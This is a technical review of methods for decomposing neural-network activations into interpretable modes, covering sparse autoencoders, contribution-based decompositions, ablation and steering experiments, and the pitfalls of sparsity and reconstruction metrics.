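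Modes may also help people understand what a network does. Fel, Picard and colleagues tested this in 2023 with CRAFT, a method that applies NMF to the activations for pieces of images. Their benchmark measured how well people could predict a classifier's decisions after seeing explanations of it, and CRAFT significantly improved those predictions in two of three scenarios. This is a harder test than naming a mode, because people may recognise "fur" in a set of pictures without knowing how it affects the network's answer.

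### Would an untrained network pass?

A good description of a mode is not evidence that the network has learned the concept if modes from a network with random weights are just as easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then described 100 modes from each autoencoder. To score each description, they marked tokens in short passages and asked a language model whether those tokens activated the mode.

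The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared, so the same word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the text must account for much of the apparent interpretability of the random networks.

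Matrix factorisation shows how this can happen. If the inputs are X = DZ and a layer multiplies them by a random matrix W, its output is WX = (WD)Z. The modes have changed from D to WD, but the loadings Z are the same. A mode that was active only for the word "bank" before the layer is still active only for "bank" after it, even though the layer is untrained. Real networks aren't linear, so the loadings won't stay exactly the same. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random nonlinear network could even make its inputs easier to describe with sparse modes.

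Heap and colleagues did, however, find a difference between the modes of trained and random networks when they measured how widely each mode's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, this spread increased with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, most modes stayed largely limited to one or a few tokens. The researchers conclude that the scores don't measure how abstract a mode is, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks.

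Replies to the paper make the same point more strongly. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that single-token modes are the easiest to score, because "active on this word" is a simple rule. The commenter notes that all the sampled modes from the random network were of this type, and adds that Bricken and colleagues tried a one-layer model with random weights in 2023 and couldn't find sensible interpretations for modes that responded to more than one token. These replies defend the modes of trained networks, but also confirm that an average score doesn't show whether the modes are interesting.

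The same caution applies to the concept-detection scores for semi-NMF. They were comparatively high in the first layer of Llama and GPT-2, but one example from Llama's first layer is a mode for the word "resonate" and its variations, and a random network might well produce a similar mode. A layer 23 mode for historical documentation is more convincing, because its contexts include stone carvings, historical narratives and forgotten texts, which share a subject but few words.

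In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, each mode had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model given descriptions of these modes identified the passages that activated them with 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. Readable loadings are therefore weak evidence that the modes point in meaningful directions.

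These modes weren't completely random, though. A mode of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a learned part of length 0.6, and the encoder could also learn when to activate it. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the modes scored above 0.7. So learning when to activate a mode seems to matter more for this score than learning its exact direction.

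Human annotations appear to be a better safeguard than generated descriptions. When Klotz and colleagues replaced a trained autoencoder with an untrained one, their matching score and the results of their test with edited pictures both dropped clearly, but a popular score based on the similarity of a mode's top images hardly changed. Class correlation in CODEC shares the advantage of using labels chosen in advance. However, replacing the autoencoder tests only the autoencoder, so we would still need an untrained ResNet-50 to measure how much of the match comes from the images and the architecture.

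### Modes in a model of the retina

In CODEC's application to the retina, the modes have to match known biology because there are no classes to recognise. Melander and colleagues analysed convolutional networks that predict how retinal ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain, respond to natural scenes. Each network has three layers, with eight channels in each of the first two and four to 17 recorded ganglion cells as outputs. Earlier work had found that the hidden units' responses correlate strongly with recordings from retinal interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells, even though those recordings weren't used to fit the networks.

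They used surprisal, −log₂ P(x), as the contribution target. Surprisal is high when the cells' joint response x is improbable. They estimated it from the cells' average responses and the correlations between cells. Suppose two cells each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If both respond one unit above their averages, the squared distance that determines the surprisal is 1.1. If one responds a unit above and the other a unit below, it is 10, because the cells usually rise and fall together. A positive contribution therefore makes the joint response more improbable, but doesn't necessarily make a particular cell fire more.

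Different modes were active when different cells fired, and grouping the cells by these modes gave very similar groups in both hidden layers. Melander and colleagues then looked at each cell's instantaneous receptive field, which is the gradient of its response with respect to the current image. Different cells could have similar receptive fields when only one mode was active, but when several were active, a cell's receptive field changed with the combination. Some receptive fields had the familiar centre and opposing surround, while others were oriented or textured.

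This could explain how a single cell can respond to different features at different moments, but so far the explanation applies only to the model. The hidden units have been matched to interneurons by what drives them, but a hidden unit's contribution also depends on how it affects the ganglion cells.

Melander and colleagues therefore present the modes as a source of hypotheses. They propose that interneurons with the features found by the model drive patterns of ganglion-cell activity that help correct errors in the retina's signal. An experimenter could test this by silencing the interneurons that correspond to one mode and checking whether the ganglion cells' receptive fields change as the model predicts. In an earlier retinal study, Tanaka and colleagues mostly reproduced known mechanisms, but they also proposed a new, untested circuit for the burst of activity that follows a missing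 flash in a regular sequence. One reviewer asked which real cell types corresponded to the three channels in that circuit, and another noted that without an experiment, we can't know whether the method had revealed anything new about the retina.

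## Do the modes describe what the network computes?

A mode can reappear in every run and match a familiar class even if the network doesn't use it. We can test in three ways whether the modes describe what the network computes. We can rebuild the layer's activity from the modes and measure the error. We can pass the rebuilt activity to the rest of the network and check whether the output stays the same. Or we can change the activity along one mode and check whether the output changes as we predicted.

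### Rebuilding, replacing and intervening

An accurate reconstruction can lose everything the output depends on. Suppose a layer has two channels, the output is ten times channel 2, and the activations on four inputs are (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1). A dictionary with the single mode (1, 0) reconstructs channel 1 exactly and sets channel 2 to zero. The reconstruction has an R² of 98%, because nearly all the variance is in channel 1. If we compute the output from this reconstruction, it is 0 for every input, when it should be 10 for the last two.

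Researchers call the damage from this replacement downstream loss. For language models, they often measure it with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model with the reconstruction gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23.

Modes fitted to contributions avoid the problem in this example. With a baseline of zero, channel 1 never contributes and channel 2 contributes 10 on two inputs, so the modes must include channel 2. However, we can't run the replacement test on reconstructed contributions, because the next layer takes activations as input.

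An unchanged output doesn't show that the modes describe what the network computes, either. When every photograph contains both a dog and a car, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the activity exactly, and replacing the activity with any of these reconstructions leaves the output unchanged. We need an intervention to distinguish the "dog" mode (2, 1, 0.5, 1.5) in one dictionary from the "dog" mode (2, 1, 0, 0) in another. Only the first raises the car channels when added to the layer.

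Few studies run all three tests. Olmo and colleagues ran the replacement test on gradient SAEs and also used the modes to steer the output. Melander and colleagues rely mainly on interventions, as do Shafran and colleagues. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering language models, also relies mainly on interventions, as does *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead decomposes the network's weights.

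| Work | Rebuilding | Replacing | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melander and colleagues | contributions and activations | not reported | removing and keeping channels |
| Shafran and colleagues | used to fit the modes | used only to choose among autoencoders | steering, amplifying groups of neurons |
| Wu and colleagues | not reported | not reported | steering |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | not reported | not reported | steering |
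| Bushnaq and colleagues | weights | output after randomly weakening parts of the weights | the same random weakening |

Steering can succeed even if the reconstruction is poor, as long as the mode points in a useful direction. Jørgensen and Hansen change one loading from z to α, rebuild the activity, and add back whatever the original reconstruction missed. All the other terms cancel, so the layer's activity changes by exactly (α − z) times the mode, however much of the activity the dictionary misses.

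### Removing and keeping channels in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues took the mode that correlated most strongly with a class and ranked the channels by their weight in that mode. In ablation experiments, they removed the top channels and measured how much of the network's accuracy on the class remained. In preservation experiments, they kept only those channels. They varied the percentage of channels and repeated the measurements on a randomly chosen off-target class to check whether the damage was specific to the target class.

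Removing 2% of the channels, selected from the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. In ResNet-50, 2% is about five channels in the narrowest blocks and 41 in the widest. Across classes, eliminating accuracy on the target class took fewer channel removals when the channels came from contribution modes than when they came from activation modes.

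To compare blocks, they plotted the remaining accuracy against the percentage of channels removed. Their score is the area between the target and off-target curves, divided by the area under the off-target curve. If the off-target class keeps 80% of its accuracy on average and the target keeps 20%, the score is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. Averages of 20% and 5% also give 0.75, even though that ablation would have removed most of the network's accuracy on both classes. The score should therefore be read alongside the two curves.

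The method also works for a broader category. Melander and colleagues added up all the modes whose loadings correlated above 0.2 with a label for dogs of any breed. Removing the channels of this combined mode in blocks 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, with little effect on other classes. When they kept only those channels, accuracy was near zero for everything except dogs.

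The ablation results are good evidence that the selected channels matter more to the target than to a typical other class, but weaker evidence that they separate the target from similar classes. ImageNet has several spider classes besides black widow, but a random off-target class is nearly always unrelated, such as a vehicle or a piece of furniture. Testing the other spider classes separately would show whether the channels represent black widows or spiders in general.

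Preservation is harder to interpret, because accuracy on a class counts only photographs of that class. A network that classifies every photograph as a black widow has perfect accuracy on black widows and zero accuracy on every other class, which is the pattern that preservation is meant to produce. This could easily happen in the last block if, for example, we keep two channels with weights of 2 and 1 for "black widow" and 0.5 each for "dog". If a photograph of a dog activates them only weakly, at 0.4 and 0.6, the logit is still 1.4 for "black widow" and only 0.5 for "dog". To rule this out, we would need to know how often the network misclassifies other photographs as black widows.

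The experiments also lack separate test images. Melander and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set to fit the modes, choose a mode for each class, and supply the photographs for the ablations. With 50 photographs per class and thousands of modes to choose from, some of the best matches may be partly due to chance. Contribution and activation modes both had this advantage, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

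### The jump between blocks 6 and 7

Ablation became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7 (the 16 blocks are numbered from 0 to 15). Melander and colleagues suggest that the way the network represents meaning may change at this depth, but the architecture changes there too. The number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024, and the feature maps shrink from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14 positions.

The doubling from 512 channels in block 6 to 1,024 in block 7 matters because the experiment removes a percentage of the channels, not a fixed number. Removing 2% means removing about 10 channels in block 6 and 20 in block 7. The dictionary has three modes per channel, so it also doubles, from 1,536 to 3,072 modes, which gives twice as many candidates for the mode that best matches a class.

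Width probably doesn't fully explain the jump. The number of channels also doubles between blocks 2 and 3 and between blocks 12 and 13, but Melander and colleagues mention a sharp increase only between blocks 6 and 7. Removing the same number of channels from blocks 6 and 7, and choosing from equally large dictionaries, would show how much of the jump remains.

### What happens when we set a channel to zero

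Removing a channel usually means setting it to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for that channel. Suppose the channel's value h lies between 2 and 5 on every photograph, and a later unit computes max(2 − h, 0), so it always outputs 0. If we set h to zero, the later unit outputs 2, which no photograph can make it do. This new signal may change the network's output, and we could mistake that change for the effect of losing the information h carried.

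One alternative is to replace h with its average over many images. If the average is 3.5, the later unit stays inactive. Another alternative is to use the channel's value on a different image. Both replacements can still create unnatural combinations of channel values, but each value is closer to what later layers received during training.

Melander and colleagues don't state which value they gave to removed channels. The choice may matter little for small ablations, because a network pushed far outside its normal range would probably have failed on the off-target classes too. It is more likely to affect the preservation results, since keeping 2% of the channels means replacing the other 98%.

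### Would a simple average do as well?

To show that the decomposition is useful for choosing channels, we need to compare it with a method that uses the same contributions but no modes. The simplest such method averages each channel's contributions over the photographs of a class and removes the channels with the highest averages. This baseline needs the class labels, but CODEC also needs them to pick the mode.

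Ranking channels by their average contribution to a class could favour channels that help every class. Suppose channel A contributes 5 on average, both on black widows and over all images, while channel B contributes 3 on black widows and almost nothing otherwise. Ranking by the class average would remove A first and damage the whole network. Subtracting the overall average from the class average puts B first. A fair test therefore compares the modes with a ranking by this difference.

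Melander and colleagues report neither version. Their closest comparison is between the best "panda" mode and the average contributions on pandas, but they don't compare the effects of removing each one's top channels. For dogs, they added up many modes, and the sum of all modes related to a category may well be close to that category's average contributions. In that case, a simple average would have found nearly the same channels.

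Comparing contribution modes with activation modes can't show how much the modes add. Contributions estimate how much a channel raises the logit, so we would expect them to select better channels for ablation than activations do, whether or not we decompose them. Contribution modes did perform better, which supports using contributions.

If the average did equally well, the modes could still be useful for finding patterns that nobody has labelled, but the claim that they give better control over known classes would lose much of its support. The test would be easy to run, because Melander and colleagues already have the contributions and averaging them requires no training.

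### Weaker matches, stronger effects in a vision transformer

Melander and colleagues ran similar ablations on ViT-B. In each of six trials per layer, they chose ten target classes, paired each with a random off-target class, and drew ten images from each. They removed between 1% and 99% of the dimensions, starting with the most prominent in the chosen mode, and compared the areas under the two accuracy curves.

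In the token features that leave each block, contribution modes were more effective than activation modes, especially in late layers, even though activation modes correlated better with classes there. In the deeper half of the network, removing the top dimensions of an activation mode harmed off-target classes more than the target class.

A dimension can therefore be a good indicator of a class without raising that class's logit. If a dimension is highly active on photographs of dogs but lowers the "dog" logit, removing it makes the network more likely to answer "dog". Melander and colleagues compare such dimensions to inhibitory neurons, which can respond to a feature while suppressing its effect.

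The effects were smaller in the MLPs and smaller still in the attention layers. Because the residual stream bypasses these layers, removing an entire layer reduces the network's performance by only about 10%. An ablation that reduced performance on the target class by that 10% and left the off-target class intact would produce a difference of 0.1 between the areas. In the MLPs, both kinds of mode came close to 0.1 at layer 10, and contribution modes did better than activation modes in the layers leading up to it. In the last attention layers, contribution modes reached about half that difference, while activation modes had almost no specific effect.

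In the last MLPs, the effect of ablation fell sharply although the modes still correlated well with classes. A mode's match with a class therefore does not reliably show how much the network depends on it. Melander and colleagues suggest that the components that matter most may have moved into the residual stream by these layers.

### Steering language models with semi-NMF

Steering adds activity to a layer instead of removing it. Shafran and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B the opening words "I think that", amplified one mode while the model continued the text, and checked whether the continuation expressed the concept in the mode's description. They tested 100 modes per layer.

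The same amplification can have very different effects in different layers, so the researchers adjusted its strength to reach seven chosen values of the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered outputs. They also tried each mode with its sign reversed, because some modes suppress a concept. They generated eight continuations for each combination of KL value and sign, or 112 per mode. GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for concept and for fluency. The researchers combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For example, a concept score of 2 and a fluency score of 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.8, compared with an ordinary mean of 1.25.

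Semi-NMF scored higher than sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activity on neutral sentences from the average on sentences that express the concept. Shafran and colleagues computed this difference from 72 sentences of each kind. In early layers, all methods had fairly high concept scores but lower combined scores, because changes there affect all later layers and often damage fluency.

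They suggest that difference-in-means picks up unrelated concepts from its examples. In the dog and car example, three of the four images contain a dog, with average activity (2.67, 1.33, 0.33, 1), and the other contains only a car, with activity (0, 0, 1, 3). The difference is (2.67, 1.33, −0.67, −2), so steering towards "dog" would also steer away from "car". More varied examples would reduce this effect, but the mode (2, 1, 0, 0) has no car component even without them.

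Two features of the test make high scores easier to reach. Shafran and colleagues kept the best result over all strengths and signs, without checking the chosen setting on new continuations. In later layers, they also wrote the descriptions from the words whose logits a mode most directly raises or lowers. If a mode directly raises the logits for words about music, we would expect amplifying it to produce text about music. A high score confirms that this effect also appears in generated text, but not that the mode is active when the model reads about music. Both choices applied to all the methods, so comparing the methods is more informative than the scores themselves.

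### Neurons for the days of the week

A more precise test by Shafran and colleagues used the neurons that the weekday modes share, along with those exclusive to a single day. If the shared neurons represent weekdays in general, amplifying them should raise the logits for all seven days. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Monday should favour Monday over the others. The results in GPT-2 Large, again after the words "I think that", were as follows:

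| Neurons amplified | Change in that day's logit | Change in the other days' logits |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven | |

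Every group of neurons raised the logit of its own day, and 40 of the 42 effects on other days were negative. The exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which slightly raised Wednesday, and Saturday's, which slightly raised Sunday. Even the weak result for Tuesday shows a clear preference. Tuesday's logit rose by only 0.5, but the logits of the other days all fell by at least 2.2, so the odds of Tuesday over any other day grew at least 15-fold.

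This is stronger evidence than a single steering score, because the modes predicted a whole pattern of increases and decreases. But the table covers only the names of days. Adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we would need to see how much amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits of unrelated words. Amplifying random groups with the same number of neurons would be another useful control.

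### Simple baselines on AxBench

The results for sparse autoencoders are less encouraging in AxBench, where Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured how well each method detects a concept in a passage and how well it steers the model towards that concept. For steering, GPT-4o-mini scored each output on whether it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it responded to the instruction. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, so that a strength that worked by chance on the first half would not inflate the score.

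 Averaged over the two models and their layers, the results were:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder mode, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
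| Autoencoder mode, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a classifier trained on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |

On language models, difference-in-means beat autoencoders with a large dictionary on both tasks, although the concepts came from the autoencoders' own list of descriptions. CODEC's lack of a baseline that subtracts the overall average from a class average therefore matters, because that calculation is almost the same as difference-in-means.

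Detection and steering results also differed, much as correlation and ablation results did in ViT-B. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder modes with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. The model may not use a direction to express a concept even if that direction identifies the concept well.

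Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor performance to the modes' descriptions, which came from an automatic process that favours single words over abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation by labelling modes with the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, they labelled a mode "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and in few others. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. These modes scored nearly as high as LoRA on AxBench, but lower than prompting.

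Part of the improvement came from selection. Before choosing the 50 matches, Jørgensen and Hansen discarded modes that they estimated would steer poorly. They report that modes chosen without this filter also had surprisingly strong effects on the output. Their results show that some autoencoder modes steer well, but AxBench is a better guide to how well a mode steers when we choose it by its published description.

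These studies don't show whether semi-NMF is better than difference-in-means. Shafran and colleagues used AxBench's scoring prompts, but they used models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions and left out the instruction-following score. Running semi-NMF on AxBench itself would allow a direct comparison.

### Decomposing the weights instead

A more basic objection is that activations reflect the data as well as the network. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a layer that only applies a linear map. As we enlarge the dictionary, features can keep splitting, for example from dogs into huskies and poodles. But the layer treats all dogs the same way, so the distinctions between breeds come from the photographs, not the layer.

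Contributions only partly avoid this problem, because they depend on both the activations and the gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that gradient-based attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance.

Their alternative, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each component c reads the activity along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. The components must sum to the original weights, so they describe how the network transforms activity rather than the activity itself.

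For each input, a small network predicts how important each component is, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the component by a random number between its importance and 1. A component with an importance of 1 is unchanged, one with an importance of 0.4 keeps between 40% and 100% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 keeps anywhere from none to all of it. Training requires the output to stay the same despite these changes, while a penalty pushes the importances towards 0. This is a stricter test than removing a fixed set of channels, because the output has to stay the same under many random combinations of partial removals.

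Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on small networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The method recovered the five columns of its first weight matrix almost exactly. When they inserted a middle layer that copies its two inputs, the method found two components for that layer, both important on almost every input, even though five features pass through it. A dictionary fitted to the layer's activations could have had a mode for each feature.

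The method still depends partly on the data, because it learns which components are important from a set of inputs. The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. In a network with 100 input features and 50 neurons, the right setting gave a single mechanism of 50 components for the output weights. When the penalty was too strong, the mechanism broke into roughly one component per feature, much like the splitting that the method is meant to avoid.

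We can recognise a wrong setting in a toy network because we know the answer, but we wouldn't know it in a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will also need more stable training. Each component belongs to a single layer, so researchers will need a way to group the components that work together. This was easy in the toy networks only because the groups were already known.

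## Does a higher sparsity score mean a better decomposition?

A sparser decomposition isn't always a better one. Bushnaq and colleagues found that too strong a sparsity penalty can break one mechanism into many pieces. Two useless dictionaries also get perfect sparsity scores. The first has a mode for every channel, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). Each mode has a Hoyer index of 1 and the dictionary rebuilds any non-negative activity exactly, but the loadings are the original activations. The second has a mode for every input, so each input needs only one nonzero loading, but the modes are the original columns of the data.

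On the four images of dogs and cars, both dictionaries are as accurate as the true modes:

| Dictionary | Average Hoyer index of the modes | Average Hoyer index of the loadings | Non-zero weights in the modes | Non-zero loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mode per channel | 1.00 | 0.56 | 4 | 10 |
| Dog and car | 0.70 | 0.75 | 4 | 5 |
| One mode per image | 0.56 | 1.00 | 10 | 4 |

The dog and car dictionary doesn't have the highest index in either column, so neither index ranks the three correctly. But it needs only nine non-zero numbers in total, compared with 14 for each of the others.

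Limiting the dictionary's size rules out a separate mode for each input. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an infinitely wide autoencoder of this kind, which could be perfectly accurate and still explain nothing. A size limit doesn't usually rule out a separate mode for each channel, because most autoencoders have more modes than the layer has channels.

### Sparser modes from sparser data

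Melander and colleagues report that contribution modes had a higher median Hoyer index than activation modes throughout ResNet-50. Both kinds came from the same layers and the same type of autoencoder, with nearly the same average R², so neither layer width nor a looser fit is likely to explain the difference.

However, the contributions were sparser than the activations even before the autoencoder was applied. CODEC's modes and loadings can't be negative, so modes can't cancel one another. If a channel is zero on every image that uses a mode, giving that channel any weight in the mode only adds error. Zeros in the data therefore tend to become zeros in the modes.

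Suppose two channels are always active together at a value of 1, but one raises the logit by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. The activation mode is (1, 1), with a Hoyer index of 0. CODEC discards the negative contribution, so the contribution mode is (1, 0), with an index of 1. The index is higher for contributions even though the autoencoder decomposes both equally well.

The result shows that contribution modes concentrate their weight on a smaller share of the channels, so there are fewer to inspect or remove. We could test whether the decomposition adds anything by setting the smallest activations on each image to zero until they are as sparse as that image's contributions, and then refitting the modes. If the gap in sparsity between activation modes and contribution modes disappeared, it came from the data. We would also need to know how sparse the loadings are, because a dictionary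 can have sparser modes by using more of them on each image. Melander and colleagues don't report this.

### The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction

Using fewer modes per input usually makes the reconstruction worse. With the dog and car modes, the squared error over the four images is 50 if we allow no modes, 5 if we allow one per image, and 0 if we allow two. Plotting the error against the number of active modes gives a trade-off curve, and a method with a lower curve is more accurate at the same sparsity.

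We need the curve because single results are hard to compare. Suppose one autoencoder uses 30 modes per token and misses 12% of the variance, while another uses 60 and misses 9%. The second may be a better method, or its error may be lower only because it is allowed more modes. We can compare their errors at the same L0 (the average number of active modes per input) or their L0 at the same error. The dictionaries should also be the same size, since a larger one can usually reach a lower error at the same L0.

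Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each new design at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, because many other scores also change with sparsity. They often measure reconstruction in a language model by the share of the model's performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activations. If the model's prediction loss is 2.5 normally, 2.7 with the reconstruction and 7.5 with the activations set to zero, the share is (7.5 − 2.7)/(7.5 − 2.5) = 96%.

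### The wrong features can fit better

A trade-off curve can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose we allow only one mode per image. With the true modes, the reconstruction of image 4 leaves out the dog, and the total error is 5. If we replace the car mode with (1, 0.5, 1, 3), a car plus half a dog, the total error falls to 2.2, even though the new mode describes neither image 3 nor image 4 correctly.

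In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that autoencoders learn mixtures like this. They built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained autoencoders with different values of L0. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered the features exactly. With 18, it mixed some of them but still found many correct ones. With 5, every mode was a mixture, and this mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features, so anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

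Better training wouldn't solve this. In a smaller experiment with five features, of which two were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the autoencoder at the correct answer but set L0 to 1.8. Training moved the modes away from that answer, blending features that often occurred together and adding negative amounts of features that rarely did. A mode for French poetry could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", for example. They also prove, in a simplified case, that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low.

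Chanin and Garriga-Alonso detect the problem without knowing the true features by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of modes, which is higher when modes share features. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers using a few loadings also worked best at roughly that L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most of these autoencoders are too sparse.

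This conclusion is less certain than the result on artificial data. A language model may not have a definite number of active features, and some of the similarity curves were too flat to show a single best value. In one layer of Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some modes and too low for others. Raising L0 can also make modes less reproducible, since TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 had fewer modes in common between runs as K increased. The similarity check is therefore more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for choosing an exact value.

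### Do gains in the trade-off carry over to other tasks?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. The autoencoders' ranking on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy often differed from their ranking on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn modes at several levels of generality, reconstructed Gemma's activations less accurately than TopK autoencoders at the same L0. Yet at typical values of L0, they scored best on five of the eight measures.

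One of these measures is feature absorption, which sparsity encourages. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with a "mammal" mode and a "pig" mode uses two loadings for a pig. It can use only one by adding the mammal direction to the pig mode and leaving the mammal mode off for pigs. The mammal mode then means "mammal except pig", which is sparser but less useful. Similarly, a mode for words beginning with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of them.

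The best L0 also depended on the task. A low L0 often helped people and language models describe the modes, while a higher L0 reduced absorption and made it easier to change one fact about a city without changing others. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

Two of the five measures that favoured Matryoshka autoencoders now look unreliable, based on tests of the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). The first, spurious correlation removal (SCR), measures how well removing a few modes stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it predicts professions. On artificial data, a perfect autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. The second, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), measures whether removing the modes for one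 class leaves classifiers for other classes intact. TPP scores at the standard setting barely correlated with how closely the modes matched the true features.

That leaves three measures that favour Matryoshka autoencoders, including absorption, which Chanin did not test. The finding that reconstruction doesn't predict other abilities still seems sound. In the audit, reconstruction error separated autoencoders more clearly than any other measure, but a precise measure can still give the wrong dictionary a better score.

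*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) adds a more direct comparison, because it starts from existing autoencoders and improves their trade-off with a short period of extra training. The paper reports that ReLU autoencoders then got better at detecting concepts and changing single facts, but worse on SCR. Changes in TopK autoencoders were smaller and less consistent.

A higher score did not clearly mean better results for CODEC either. Its R² ranged from about 0.7 to 0.95 across settings, and raising the threshold on the loadings from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered it. But when Melander and colleagues removed the channels chosen from the modes, the damage was about equally specific to the target class in every setting. They tested only ten random pairs of classes per setting, so they could have missed small differences.

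### Sparsity and interpretability scores

More recent work tests whether sparsity makes single neurons easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a language model that keeps only its largest neuron activations, so the sparsity is part of the model. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons and then used each description to judge whether the neuron was active in 20 new examples:

| Model | Accuracy (0.5 is chance) |
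|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 0.667 |
| Dense, same validation loss | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest version | 0.565 |

The comparison at equal width is the most useful because it shows that the gain doesn't come from having more neurons. The gap is also far larger than the noise Chanin measured in a similar score, where a difference of about 0.016 between two autoencoders was already reliable. But this evidence is about training a model to be sparse, so it doesn't show that making a dictionary sparser reveals more about an existing model.

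An accuracy of 0.866 is also little evidence of how abstract the neurons are, since modes from random networks can do well on such tests if they respond to single words. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in these scores to choices in the scoring process. Comparing two levels of sparsity therefore requires the same describing model, scoring model and examples for both.

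Image-based scores raise a similar concern. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK autoencoders and evaluates the modes mainly by how similar their most strongly activating images are. Similar images can share several features, so a high score doesn't show which feature the mode responds to. Changing one attribute at a time, as Klotz and colleagues did, would help identify it.

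### Counting the whole description

Making the modes sparse can lengthen the description of the loadings, and vice versa, so one remedy is to count the length of both. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) defines the description length of an autoencoder as the number of bits needed to write down its loadings plus the number needed for its decoder. We would then prefer the autoencoder with the shortest description among those whose error is below a chosen limit.

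This penalises both of the useless dictionaries. In the last block of ResNet-50, with 2,048 channels and 50,000 images, one mode per channel requires up to 102 million loadings, and one mode per image requires up to 102 million weights. A dictionary of 6,144 modes has 12.6 million weights at most. If 50 modes were active on each image, the loadings would add another 2.5 million numbers, for a total of about 15 million. (A full count would also include the bits that identify the active modes.)

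Description length can still favour a mode for a combination over separate modes for its parts. A third mode for a dog beside a car adds four non-zero weights, but each photograph that shows the two in the same proportions then needs one loading instead of two. If we count non-zero numbers, the third mode shortens the description once there are more than four such photographs, even though the dog and car modes already explain them.

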